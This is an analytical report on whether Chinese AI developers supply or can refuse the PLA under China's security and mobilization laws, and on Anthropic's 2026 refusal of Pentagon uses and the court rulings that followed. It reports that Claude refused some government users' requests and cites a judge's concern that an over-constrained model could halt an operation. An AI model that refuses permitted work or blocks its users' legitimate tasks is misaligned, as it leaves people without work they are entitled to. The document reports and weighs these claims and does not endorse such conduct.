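The claim that DeepSeek itself works with the military comes mainly from the unnamed State Department official whom Moolenaar and his colleagues quoted in their letter to the Pentagon. The official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek's support for the military went "above and beyond" open-source access to its models and would probably continue (Taipei Times, 2025).

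The official said that DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. This would count as defense engagement, because the PLA could not get such help by downloading a model. The official also said that the company appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and the defense industry, which Reuters could not verify. These records are weaker evidence than the number suggests, because a request for a server that runs DeepSeek would count as a mention. The alleged services would be much stronger evidence, but the official did not publish a contract or name the institutions.

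The same official accused DeepSeek of sharing user data with Beijing's surveillance apparatus and of using shell companies in Southeast Asia to get restricted American chips, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. Neither accusation describes work for the PLA.

In October 2025, Reuters asked DeepSeek and China's defense ministry about military use of AI, but neither replied, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Reuters also said it could not verify all the tenders that Cheung and Lau had seen.

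Much of the other evidence concerns researchers who use DeepSeek's models. According to a Reuters review summarised by The Decoder, researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system could analyse 10,000 combat scenarios in 48 seconds, a task that would take a conventional planning team 48 hours. Cheung and Lau cite a senior engineer at a state-owned aircraft design institute who said his team was using DeepSeek.

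Researchers at one People's Liberation Army academy thought DeepSeek's R1 model was too large for small autonomous vehicles in the field, and that the more compact V3 reasoned less well and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively.

In a January 2026 letter to the US Commerce Secretary, Moolenaar also claimed that the American chipmaker Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help with models that the Chinese military later used (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*). Later military use does not show that either company supplied the PLA.

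### Zhipu's Entity List entry and the reported visits

The Commerce Department added Zhipu and its subsidiaries to the Entity List in January 2025, saying they were advancing China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. The company was still on the list in November 2026, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

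To add a company, the government needs only reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests. The accusation against Zhipu is more direct than the Pentagon's finding that Alibaba is affiliated with a ministry, but the published explanation does not identify a contract, a product or a military customer.

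In November 2026, the House committees reported, according to IANS, that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees understood the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company.

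If the committees are right, the visits are stronger evidence than a tender that specifies GLM. A military unit can download Zhipu's open-weight models without going to the company's offices, so repeated visits suggest that the bureau wanted something more, such as technical help or early access. The bureau also had an obvious reason to be interested, since the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, identified Zhipu's newest model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released.

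But the committees did not say what the visitors discussed. The visitors might have asked for help and not received it, or come to talk about protecting the company from foreign spies. Contact with a military unit therefore does not establish that Zhipu supplied it. The committees received classified briefings and wrote a classified annex, so they may have evidence that is not public.

Zhipu also has an indirect research link to the PLA. The company grew out of Tsinghua University, where its founders were researchers, and Tsinghua won seven contracts in the Georgetown data. One was for software that generates virtual targets for drones, which could help test their targeting systems. The contracts are not evidence that Zhipu itself worked for the PLA.

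### Baidu, Tencent, SenseTime and Moonshot

In 2019, Kania described a joint research laboratory between Baidu and a state-owned defense conglomerate. Because Baidu chose to set up the laboratory, or at least agreed to it, this is better evidence of engagement than the Pentagon's finding that Baidu is affiliated with MIIT. However, the laboratory predates Baidu's current language models and does not show that Baidu has supplied them to the PLA.

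In January 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at a PLA university had tested a military AI system with Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, and a model from iFlytek. Baidu said it had no partnership with the university and did not know about the project, and that if the researchers had used Ernie Bot, it would have been the public version. Unlike an open-weight model, a chatbot runs on its developer's computers, so Baidu could in principle have records of such use. But providing a chatbot to the public does not amount to agreeing to a military project.

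The main allegation against Tencent is the Pentagon's finding that it is indirectly affiliated with the PLA. Tencent called its listing a mistake and said it was neither a military company nor a military supplier. Outsiders cannot weigh the finding against Tencent's denial without knowing what the affiliation is. It could be anything from a shared research project to a distant connection through an investor.

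The better-known allegations against SenseTime concern surveillance. In October 2019, the Commerce Department added SenseTime and iFlytek to the Entity List over the treatment of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The United States later banned American investment in SenseTime over similar accusations, which the company called unfounded. If SenseTime sold facial recognition to the police, it worked for the state, but not necessarily for the PLA. The Pentagon did allege military ties when it listed SenseTime in 2026, but it gave the same grounds as for Baidu and Alibaba.

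Purchasing records show that in May 2026 the PLA wanted to run Moonshot's Kimi on its own network, which is evidence of interest in an open-weight model. According to NDTV, Moonshot has denied an American accusation that it built its Kimi K3 model by distillation, which means training on another model's output. That accusation is about copying American technology, not military work.

### Evidence of direct supply

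The published evidence does not show that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu or Moonshot has sold AI directly to the PLA. American officials have alleged that Alibaba and DeepSeek directly helped the PLA, and the reported visits to Zhipu could be a sign that it did too. Baidu's joint laboratory is evidence of research with the defense industry rather than a sale to the military. iFlytek is the closest to a documented supplier because its former subsidiary won contracts, but the connection between the two companies remains unclear.

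An award notice naming a frontier developer or its cloud subsidiary as the winner would settle whether that company works for the military. The requests for DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi are a good place to start, because some of them probably led to award notices. Those notices usually also list up to three bidders, and even a losing bid would be evidence of consent, since it would show that the developer had sought military work. McFaul and Bresnick have said that a fuller Georgetown study of the PLA's purchases of language models is forthcoming.

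Costello, of the data company WireScreen, studied the PLA's purchases of Nvidia chips and found that military buyers increasingly relied on intermediaries, shell companies and firms that rent out computing power. If the PLA buys AI services in a similar way, the developer's name may appear only in a subcontract and not in the award notice.

The decisive evidence would then be an agreement between the middleman and the developer, such as a paid licence, a support contract or an order to adapt a model, along with proof that the developer knew the customer was military. For Zhipu, a work order from the 1st Bureau would show that the visits had led to work. For DeepSeek, the agreement would be a contract for the services that the State Department official said it had provided to PLA research institutions.

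## Whether a Chinese developer can refuse the military

A Chinese company that refuses an assigned military task during a national mobilization breaks the law. Its obligations in peacetime are less clear, because Chinese laws require companies to support national defense and intelligence work but do not plainly require an AI developer to sell its models to the PLA. Officials can also press a company to cooperate without relying on any defense law.

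### What the law demands

Article 7 of the National People's Congress's *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) is the best-known basis for the claim that Chinese companies must help the state. The *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020, official translation in China Daily) sets out wider duties to the armed forces. The Data Security Law of 2021 covers access to data.

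The fourth relevant law is the National Defense Mobilization Law. China's legislature adopted a revised version on August 28, 2026, effective October 1, according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026). The table relies on the April draft, NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026). The draft had 80 articles and the final law has 82, so some details may have changed.

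| Law | What a company must do | When | Penalties and compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law | Support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work | At any time | Workplace discipline, a warning, up to 15 days' detention or prosecution for obstruction; compensation for property losses |
| National Defense Law | Support national defense and help the armed forces with training, readiness and operations | At any time, but requisition is for mobilization | Unspecified legal liability for refusing; possible compensation for direct economic losses |
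| Data Security Law | Cooperate when police or state security agencies need data | At any time, after official approval | Warnings and fines |
| National Defense Mobilization Law (draft) | Put military production first and accept requisition of property | Mostly after a decision to mobilize | Fines and forced performance; compensation for direct economic losses |

The intelligence law gives the PLA's intelligence agencies, like the police and the state security organs, a right to assistance. The Cyberspace Force bureau whose officers reportedly visited Zhipu might be able to invoke the law if it counts as a military intelligence agency. An army unit could not invoke it to get a model for drafting routine documents, because that is not intelligence work.

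The law does not define "support". Its list of what agents may requisition covers vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings, but not software. It penalises obstruction but does not make clear whether a polite refusal counts. Companies may complain about agents who exceed or abuse their powers, and the law forbids retaliation for doing so, but it provides no procedure for declining a lawful request. A complaint would also need someone willing to rule against the security services, and Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* describes China's judicial system as not meaningfully independent of the party.

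Commentators disagree about how much Article 7 compels. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, treats it as an announcement that the party would make its citizens and companies steal secrets from the rest of the world. Tanner's *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017) describes the law's obligations as "ill-defined and open-ended". The Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* also finds a duty to cooperate, but notes that the law partly codifies existing practice.

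Kania and Lorand Laskai are more sceptical in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security in Washington. They accept that the intelligence law and similar security laws impose broad, vague duties that officials could stretch to cover military technology. But they argue that none of these laws sets up a system of compulsory technology transfer.

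Tanner's description fits the text best. The vague wording gives an intelligence agency plenty of room to demand help, but a duty to help with intelligence work does not oblige a developer to equip the army.

The National Defense Law comes closer to covering ordinary military supply. Article 7 requires companies to fulfil their "national defense duties and tasks", and Article 11 makes anyone who refuses their defense obligations legally responsible. Under Article 56, in China Daily's translation, organisations provide "convenience or other assistance" for military training, readiness and operations. Training and readiness go on in peacetime. An official could cite all three articles to a reluctant developer.

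However, the same law treats military purchasing partly as a market. According to China Daily, Article 38 keeps defense production under state leadership and "planned control", but also calls for fair competition and promises preferential policies to those who take military orders. The duties to keep secrets, finish on time and ensure quality apply to organizations that have accepted such work. Beijing would have less need to offer incentives if every company already had to accept any order.

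Article 35 of the Data Security Law requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate crimes. Such a request could cover people's conversations with a chatbot, but it would not oblige the developer to build anything for the PLA. American counterintelligence officials have also concentrated on access to data. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC 2023) warned that China's security laws give the government wider grounds to obtain and control data that American firms hold in China.

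### What changes when the state mobilizes

The mobilization law is the strongest of the four, but most of its powers depend on a formal decision to mobilize. Under the draft, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to mobilize all or part of the country, and the president then issues the order. If a direct threat requires an immediate response, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission can take the necessary measures while reporting to the Standing Committee.

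The final law defines mobilization as a response to threats to China's "development interests" as well as to its territory and security. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Beijing Is Preparing a Legal Framework for Mobilizing Resources* (2026) describes these wider grounds as the key change. "Development interests" is vague enough that it might cover a foreign embargo on advanced chips.

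Once the state decides to mobilize, companies that supply technology, data or software for military production must put that work first. Local governments can requisition civilian property if stockpiles cannot meet the need in time. A PLA unit must apply to the government for the property, and the government gives the owner a receipt, returns the property after use and pays "fair and reasonable" compensation for direct losses. Thorne (2024), explaining the process to a US congressional commission, also presented requisition as a power for a crisis.

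The draft defines the property that officials can requisition as facilities, equipment, premises and other goods. This clearly includes a data centre, but it is less clear whether it includes the trained parameters of a model the developer has kept private.

Two of the draft's provisions might apply in peacetime. One allows the PLA to requisition civilian resources for exercises and training, under separate rules made by the cabinet and the Central Military Commission. The other allows governments to fine a company that refuses or deliberately delays "military procurement". The draft limits some other offences to the period after a decision to mobilize, but it does not set that limit for this one.

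The second provision could be read broadly, as letting officials punish a developer for turning down a PLA contract at any time. It is more natural to read it as applying only once mobilization has begun, because the law is about mobilization and its main article on procurement covers fulfilling contracts after that point. The final law punishes companies that refuse their mobilization duties, with fines, forced performance and in some cases criminal liability, according to Adevărul's *China își pune economia pe picior de război* (2026), a Romanian summary of Chinese state media reports. The summary does not show which reading is correct.

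Accounts also differ on whether the law mentions AI. Datenna, which sells research on Chinese firms' ties to the state, claims in *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) that Article 8 brings AI "explicitly" into the mobilization system. The sentence China Daily quotes refers only to "advanced technologies" and "emerging fields". Life.ru's *ИИ, дроны и квантовые технологии* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the law does not list the fields, although experts the newspaper interviewed think they include AI. Officials would probably also include AI, but AI developers have no separate duties.

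Samantha Hoffman, who studies China's mobilization system, thinks the law matters well before a war. In *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, she argues that AI developers are directly accountable to wartime planning. She describes Moonshot's Kimi K3 as part of a legal system that treats the model as a "mobilizable asset". In her view, companies must always be ready for conversion to military use.

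The draft partly supports her. It requires companies to give officials statistics about their capacity on request. Those with assigned tasks in military research or production must also stockpile the software and data they would need, train specialist teams and hold drills. The final law added data and software to what must be held in reserve, according to an October 2026 report by the Thai news site RYT9, which cites the Japanese news agency Kyodo.

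But these duties mostly fall on companies that have an assigned task or work in certain industries. The draft's list of industries that must train support teams in peacetime includes telecommunications and cybersecurity but does not name AI. Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, would fit the list more easily than a company that only trains models. Even for Alibaba, preparing to support the PLA in a war would not require giving the PLA the latest Qwen model today.

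### The 2021 critique of compulsory fusion

Kania and Laskai wrote their paper to correct common American claims about military-civil fusion, including Pence and Pompeo's claims that the law makes companies share technology with the PLA. They also rejected the investor Peter Thiel's claim that a constitutional amendment required China to share all its research with the military. The amendment was to the Communist Party's constitution, which binds only party members, and it merely added fusion to a list of strategies for them to carry out.

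Researchers found no statute that required companies to take part in military-civil fusion. China's legislature put a law to promote fusion on its agenda in 2012 and had a draft by the fall of 2018, but the draft made little progress over the next two years. Chinese experts meanwhile complained that fusion lacked an adequate legal basis. Their complaints would be hard to explain if companies already had a clear duty to take part.

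The 2026 mobilization law weakens this argument somewhat. According to Datenna, it turns fusion principles previously scattered across various policies into national law. But the new provisions mainly concern preparing for war and converting to a war footing, so they do little to weaken the point about routine supply. Under the April draft, the state would also rely on market mechanisms and "encourage and support" organisations that take part in military research and production.

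Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, later called fusion "a consequential component" of Beijing's strategy to catch up with and surpass the United States. This is a judgment about the policy's importance, not about whether it compels companies to take part.

### Pressure outside the statutes

Kania and Laskai write that the party-state "does not need a law to compel a company to turn over technology", so their critique does not imply that Chinese companies are free to refuse. If the military or government badly wanted something a company had, officials could use pressure outside the law. An American company in that position could more readily go to court or to the press.

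Officials can apply such pressure in several ways. The party has committees inside technology companies, and under Xi it has increasingly tied favourable financing to serving party goals. State investors have taken small stakes with special rights, often called "golden shares", in subsidiaries of some large internet companies. AI developers also need official approval to offer chatbots to the public. Some depend on government customers or on imported chips that Beijing can discourage them from buying.

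Beijing has also named several developers to a "national team" for AI, with Baidu responsible for autonomous vehicles, Alibaba's cloud business for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for voice technology. Kania and Laskai consider the obligations that come with this privileged status ambiguous. None of the four fields is military, but a company that relies on official favour has a reason to help when officials ask for something else.

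The campaign against Alibaba and its finance affiliate, Ant Group, is the best-known example of what Chinese regulators can do to a large company. In November 2020, regulators halted Ant's stock market listing, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to start. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised financial regulators in a speech. In April 2021, the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion.

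In this campaign, officials badly hurt one of China's most powerful companies using only financial and competition rules. They could do the same to a developer that displeased them by refusing military work. The campaign did not concern the PLA, however, and regulators had ordinary reasons to worry about Ant's lending and Alibaba's treatment of merchants.

These tools do not guarantee obedience. According to Kania and Laskai, studies of Chinese corporate governance found that even state-owned companies do not always follow party orders, and often comply only symbolically when they do. Among private companies, the best predictor of compliance was whether the board or chief executive had political connections.

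Coercion also works better for some purposes than others. Officials might force a company to hand over a particular invention. But a complex weapon system can have tens of thousands of components from thousands of suppliers, and Kania and Laskai doubt that coercion could sustain cooperation on that scale. With an AI model, officials could force a company to hand over a copy of the trained parameters. Adapting the model to military tasks and keeping it up to date would be harder to force, because it takes months of work that engineers can do well or badly.

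### Why companies bid, and why some cannot

Published PLA purchasing records suggest that the military has plenty of willing suppliers. In Georgetown's data on AI-related contracts, McFaul and colleagues counted 3,789 organisations that had bid at least once, of which 1,560 won a contract. Most of the contracts were small. The 2,090 award notices that gave a price totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000.

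McFaul and colleagues think companies compete for such sums partly because one successful public contract can lead to others that the PLA awards by invitation or without competition. These contracts can be more profitable than civilian sales. Registered military suppliers also benefit from government subsidies and a better reputation. Many of the nontraditional vendors advertise their dual-use technology on their websites, which suggests they see military work as an opportunity.

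The 3,789 bidders include state-owned companies and universities, so not all of them are private companies that volunteered. Award notices also don't show whether an official pressured a company to bid. But officials would have little reason to force companies into a competition where most of the known bidders won nothing.

Beijing has also offered investment. By 2021 it had more than 35 funds for companies involved in military-civil fusion, with planned capital of over $68.5 billion, according to Kania and Laskai. They warn that some funds may not have raised or spent the sums they announced, and that some of the money may have gone back to the state-owned defense industry.

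Many private companies that wanted defense work had trouble getting it. Chinese experts estimated that only 2% of private high-tech companies did defense work in 2019, mainly in supporting roles, up from less than 1% in 2010. State-owned conglomerates guarded their position, and newcomers struggled with licensing and secrecy requirements. In 2016 only around 1,000 private companies held the licence for weapons research and production, although not all defense work required it.

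Private companies seem to have done better in recent AI purchasing. McFaul and colleagues found that nontraditional vendors won 61% of the contracts on which they were listed as bidders, close to the 63% for state-owned companies. The true rates are lower, because the notices list only the three most competitive bids. The figures also leave out companies that gave up before bidding, so they are stronger evidence of falling barriers for companies already in the system than for those trying to enter.

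Foreign investment is a barrier especially relevant to large AI developers. In 2021, Kania and Laskai reported that companies with foreign investors, including investors from Hong Kong and Macau, could not get the licences needed to take full part in military-civil fusion. Officials could make exceptions for valuable companies but often seemed reluctant. The cybersecurity company Qihoo 360 moved its stock market listing from the United States to China, apparently to show its loyalty.

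Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, would therefore have had trouble getting the most sensitive contracts even if it wanted them. A company may lack military contracts because the PLA distrusts it rather than because it refused them. The rule would not necessarily have kept Alibaba from selling ordinary cloud services or office software to a military customer.

### Delay, avoidance and refusal

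Chinese technology companies have sometimes resisted officials. When the national internet regulator asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, Didi hesitated, then handed over paper printouts, which were much harder to use than digital files. Tencent and Alibaba at first refused to give user data to the central bank for a credit-scoring programme. Kania and Laskai use these cases to argue that companies can stall, but caution that the cases do not prove companies have real autonomy.

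The examples are weaker evidence now than when Kania and Laskai published them. All three concerned civilian agencies, and they wrote before the government had finished its crackdown on Alibaba. In 2022, the internet regulator fined Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for breaking data rules. The fine was not for frustrating the regulator with printouts, but a company that once did so would probably be more careful today.

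Large developers have a commercial reason to avoid the PLA. Kania and Laskai expected visible military ties to hurt Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent abroad, since all three had international ambitions. Alibaba's lawsuit against the Pentagon supports this, since it claims that being labeled a military company is causing Alibaba irreparable harm. The drone maker DJI acted on a similar concern in April 2022, when it suspended business in Russia and Ukraine to help keep its products out of combat. That decision affected two foreign armies, so it doesn't show what DJI would do if the PLA asked it for drones.

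These companies had some dealings with the PLA despite their international ambitions. Baidu and iFlytek helped the Central Military Commission's equipment department organise a contest in using machine reading for military intelligence. Alibaba's cloud business apparently supported data centres meant to promote military-civil fusion, and one of its vice presidents took part in a military conference on big data. Concern about foreign customers may have led the companies to keep such work small or quiet rather than give it up.

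Some developers have also published terms that exclude military use. The licence for DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, prohibited all military use. Zhipu's licence for ChatGLM-6B, an open model from 2023, had a similar ban, and neither licence made an exception for the PLA. These terms are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the compulsion argument, which holds that a Chinese company cannot even express reluctance about military work.

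Licence terms that forbid military use are weak evidence that a developer would refuse the military. Lists of forbidden uses are common in licences for open models, and the companies may have adopted standard wording without thinking of the PLA. A developer also gives up little by prohibiting a use if it never enforces the prohibition. In January 2025, DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a short open-source licence that allows any use. DeepSeek had a good commercial reason for the change, since a simple licence attracts users, so the change is not a sign that officials objected to the earlier terms.

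None of the examples above involves a developer that received a request from the PLA, refused it and carried on with its business. Such a case would be stronger evidence that a Chinese developer can refuse the military.

### Why refusals might be invisible

If Chinese developers never publicly refuse the PLA, one possible reason is that they seldom need to. The PLA can download many of the best Chinese models, and when it wants help running them, it can hire one of the thousands of companies that bid for such work. A developer that doesn't want military business can avoid it by not bidding. Public confrontations like Anthropic's would then be rare even if Chinese companies were free to have them, because the PLA does not depend on any single developer.

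The other explanation is that refusals happen but companies cannot talk about them. The intelligence law requires anyone who learns of intelligence work to keep it secret, and the National Defense Law protects military secrets. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Kinas underrättelselag* (2025) notes that China has added a category, "work secrets", for information that is not a state secret but could do harm if released. The institute thinks this makes the rules even less clear. A developer's lawyers might well advise it to keep quiet about any approach from the PLA. The Ant campaign gave companies another reason to stay quiet.

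The disputes with Didi, Tencent and Alibaba became public even though none of the companies had much to gain from publicity. Fewer requests from intelligence agencies would leak, because they are more secret than requests from a central bank. But a long-standing practice of forcing AI developers into military work should still leave some trace. Former employees might describe it after moving abroad, or a company might lose its financing for no apparent reason.

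The first explanation probably accounts for most routine purchasing, where the PLA can choose from many willing suppliers and open models. The second is more plausible when the military wants something only the developer can provide, such as an unreleased model, help from its engineers or its users' data. A right to refuse would also matter most in these cases.

The Chinese state therefore has the power to compel an AI developer. The mobilization law grants this power in wartime, and in peacetime officials have enough informal leverage to make a determined refusal very risky. There is much less evidence that the state regularly uses this power to obtain AI for the PLA, and the purchasing data suggest that it relies on incentives instead. The claim that Chinese and American developers' positions differ in kind is well supported if it means that a Chinese developer lacks dependable protection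 against the state, but not if it means that Beijing routinely forces developers to work for the military.

China Daily reports that regulations supporting the mobilization law are still to come, and these could change this assessment. If they let governments fine a company for declining a military contract in peacetime, Pompeo's phrase "under penalty of law" would become much more accurate. If they limit the penalty to companies with assigned tasks or signed contracts, a developer could still legally decline in some cases.

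Evidence of how officials treated a particular developer would be even stronger. A written order to supply a model, or a penalty for not supplying one, would show that the state uses its power to compel developers. If a developer refused the PLA and kept normal access to chips, financing and government contracts for several years afterward, that would show that a Chinese developer can refuse and stay in business.

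## Whether an American developer can refuse the military

An American developer can refuse military work and stay in business, but refusing became much riskier in 2026. The government did not punish Google when it left Project Maven in 2018. But when Anthropic refused part of what the Pentagon wanted in February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried to cut the company off from every federal agency and every business that supplies the military. One court has blocked most of those measures, but another has let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it.

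Google had been using image recognition to help Maven analyse drone footage. After thousands of employees protested, it announced in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. The Pentagon turned to other companies for the work, but it did not hold the decision against Google. In December 2022 it chose Google as one of four cloud computing suppliers, under contracts worth up to $9 billion in total. Google had only given up a project, whereas Anthropic wanted to keep working for the military while limiting what the military did with its model.

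### How the Anthropic negotiations failed

By December 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about only two limits, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails about them for three months with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The US District Court for the Northern District of California later reviewed the emails. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and Anthropic feared that using it for mass surveillance could gather more information about Americans than the user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

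Two incidents worried the Pentagon. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 4 meeting that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Later, an Anthropic executive asked a software supplier about Claude's use in an overseas operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that press articles in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Michael treated the question as a challenge to the operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about ethics, the law or Claude's ability to do the job.

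Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. According to an account by Anthropic's head of policy, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses".

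Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without its restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain risk designation and his ban on any commercial activity between Anthropic and the military's contractors. He signed the formal findings on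 March 3.

Agencies including the Treasury and the State Department dropped Claude within days. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. The company estimated that the full set of measures would eliminate 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

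### The two laws behind the designation

Hegseth made two designations, each under a different law. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code dates from a time when Congress feared that foreign suppliers might plant malicious code in military systems. Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) sets out the newer law.

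| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the Pentagon may do | Exclude the company from purchases for national security systems | Bar contracts with the company and subcontracts that use it for Pentagon work |
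| Notice to the company | The law sets no requirement for advance notice | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless urgent security needs justify a delay |
| Court that heard Anthropic's case | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful, September 25, 2026 |

Under both laws, Hegseth had to find in writing that exclusion was necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. Neither law lets the Pentagon stop its contractors from doing unrelated business with a company.

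Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. It had to file the second directly in the D.C. Circuit because companies must challenge section 4713 exclusions there within 60 days (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Section 3252 limits some kinds of court review when the Pentagon restricts disclosure of its reasons, but Lawfare argued that Anthropic had several ways around those limits.

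### Judge Lin's finding of retaliation

On March 26, seventeen days after Anthropic sued, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures challenged in the California case. On August 27 she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech.

To win on this claim, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions. Lin pointed to Trump's and Hegseth's posts, which attacked the company's ideology and "sanctimonious rhetoric". In his four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael also wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was increasingly hostile in the press. Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk in Pentagon records from before the dispute became public.

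The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin rejected this partly because the government had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. If so, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the supposed danger. She also found it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage, because Michael had emailed Anthropic on March 4, a day after the designation, to say a deal was "very close".

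Lin held that the designation also failed under section 3252. She read the law as aimed at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly. Pentagon rules also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic, and finished it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The government had also given Anthropic no chance to correct officials' mistaken belief that the company might control Claude after delivery.

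The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for his ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic, but he never withdrew it. Lin noted that the Pentagon could enforce such a ban quietly, by not giving new contracts to companies that ignored it. A court order offers limited protection against this, because a contractor might drop Claude to be safe and never say why.

Lin said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and did not order it to buy anything from Anthropic. She also rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her ruling protects a developer from retaliation for criticising the government but does not guarantee it military business.

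### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

Anthropic did worse in its other case, where the D.C. Circuit declined on April 8 to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the challenge. The judges contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of interfering in military purchasing during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The same three judges who later decided the case issued that order, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) shows. The designation has therefore been in force since March.

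On September 25 the court upheld the Pentagon's labeling of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, in an opinion joined by Judge Neomi Rao, interpreted the word "manipulate" broadly. The two judges reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by deliberately training it to refuse certain tasks. Katsas accepted that the company has "noble intentions", but wrote that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

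The majority also found enough evidence that these restrictions could cause problems. Claude had refused government users' requests more than once, and PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) says the refusals involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages describing violence. The majority added that the argument over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would do what it needed. According to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas warned that a model with too many constraints might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail.

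The majority's evidence combines restrictions trained into Claude, such as its refusal to help make biological weapons, with contractual ones. The two limits in dispute were only contractual. If the Pentagon was worried that the model would refuse requests, a new contract clause would not have prevented that. The evidence of refusals supports testing Claude carefully more than it supports demanding an any-lawful-use clause.

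On free speech, the two courts interpreted the same events differently. The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain harmed the company. But Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it an award in July 2025 and acted only after negotiations failed. In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority concluded that the Pentagon was responding to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term.

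Developers have more to fear from this reasoning than from Lin's finding that the government punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Under Lin's finding, a developer that refuses quietly has little to worry about, and one that speaks out can sue. But if the refusal itself was a lawful reason for the exclusion, a quiet refusal is no safer than a public one. Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

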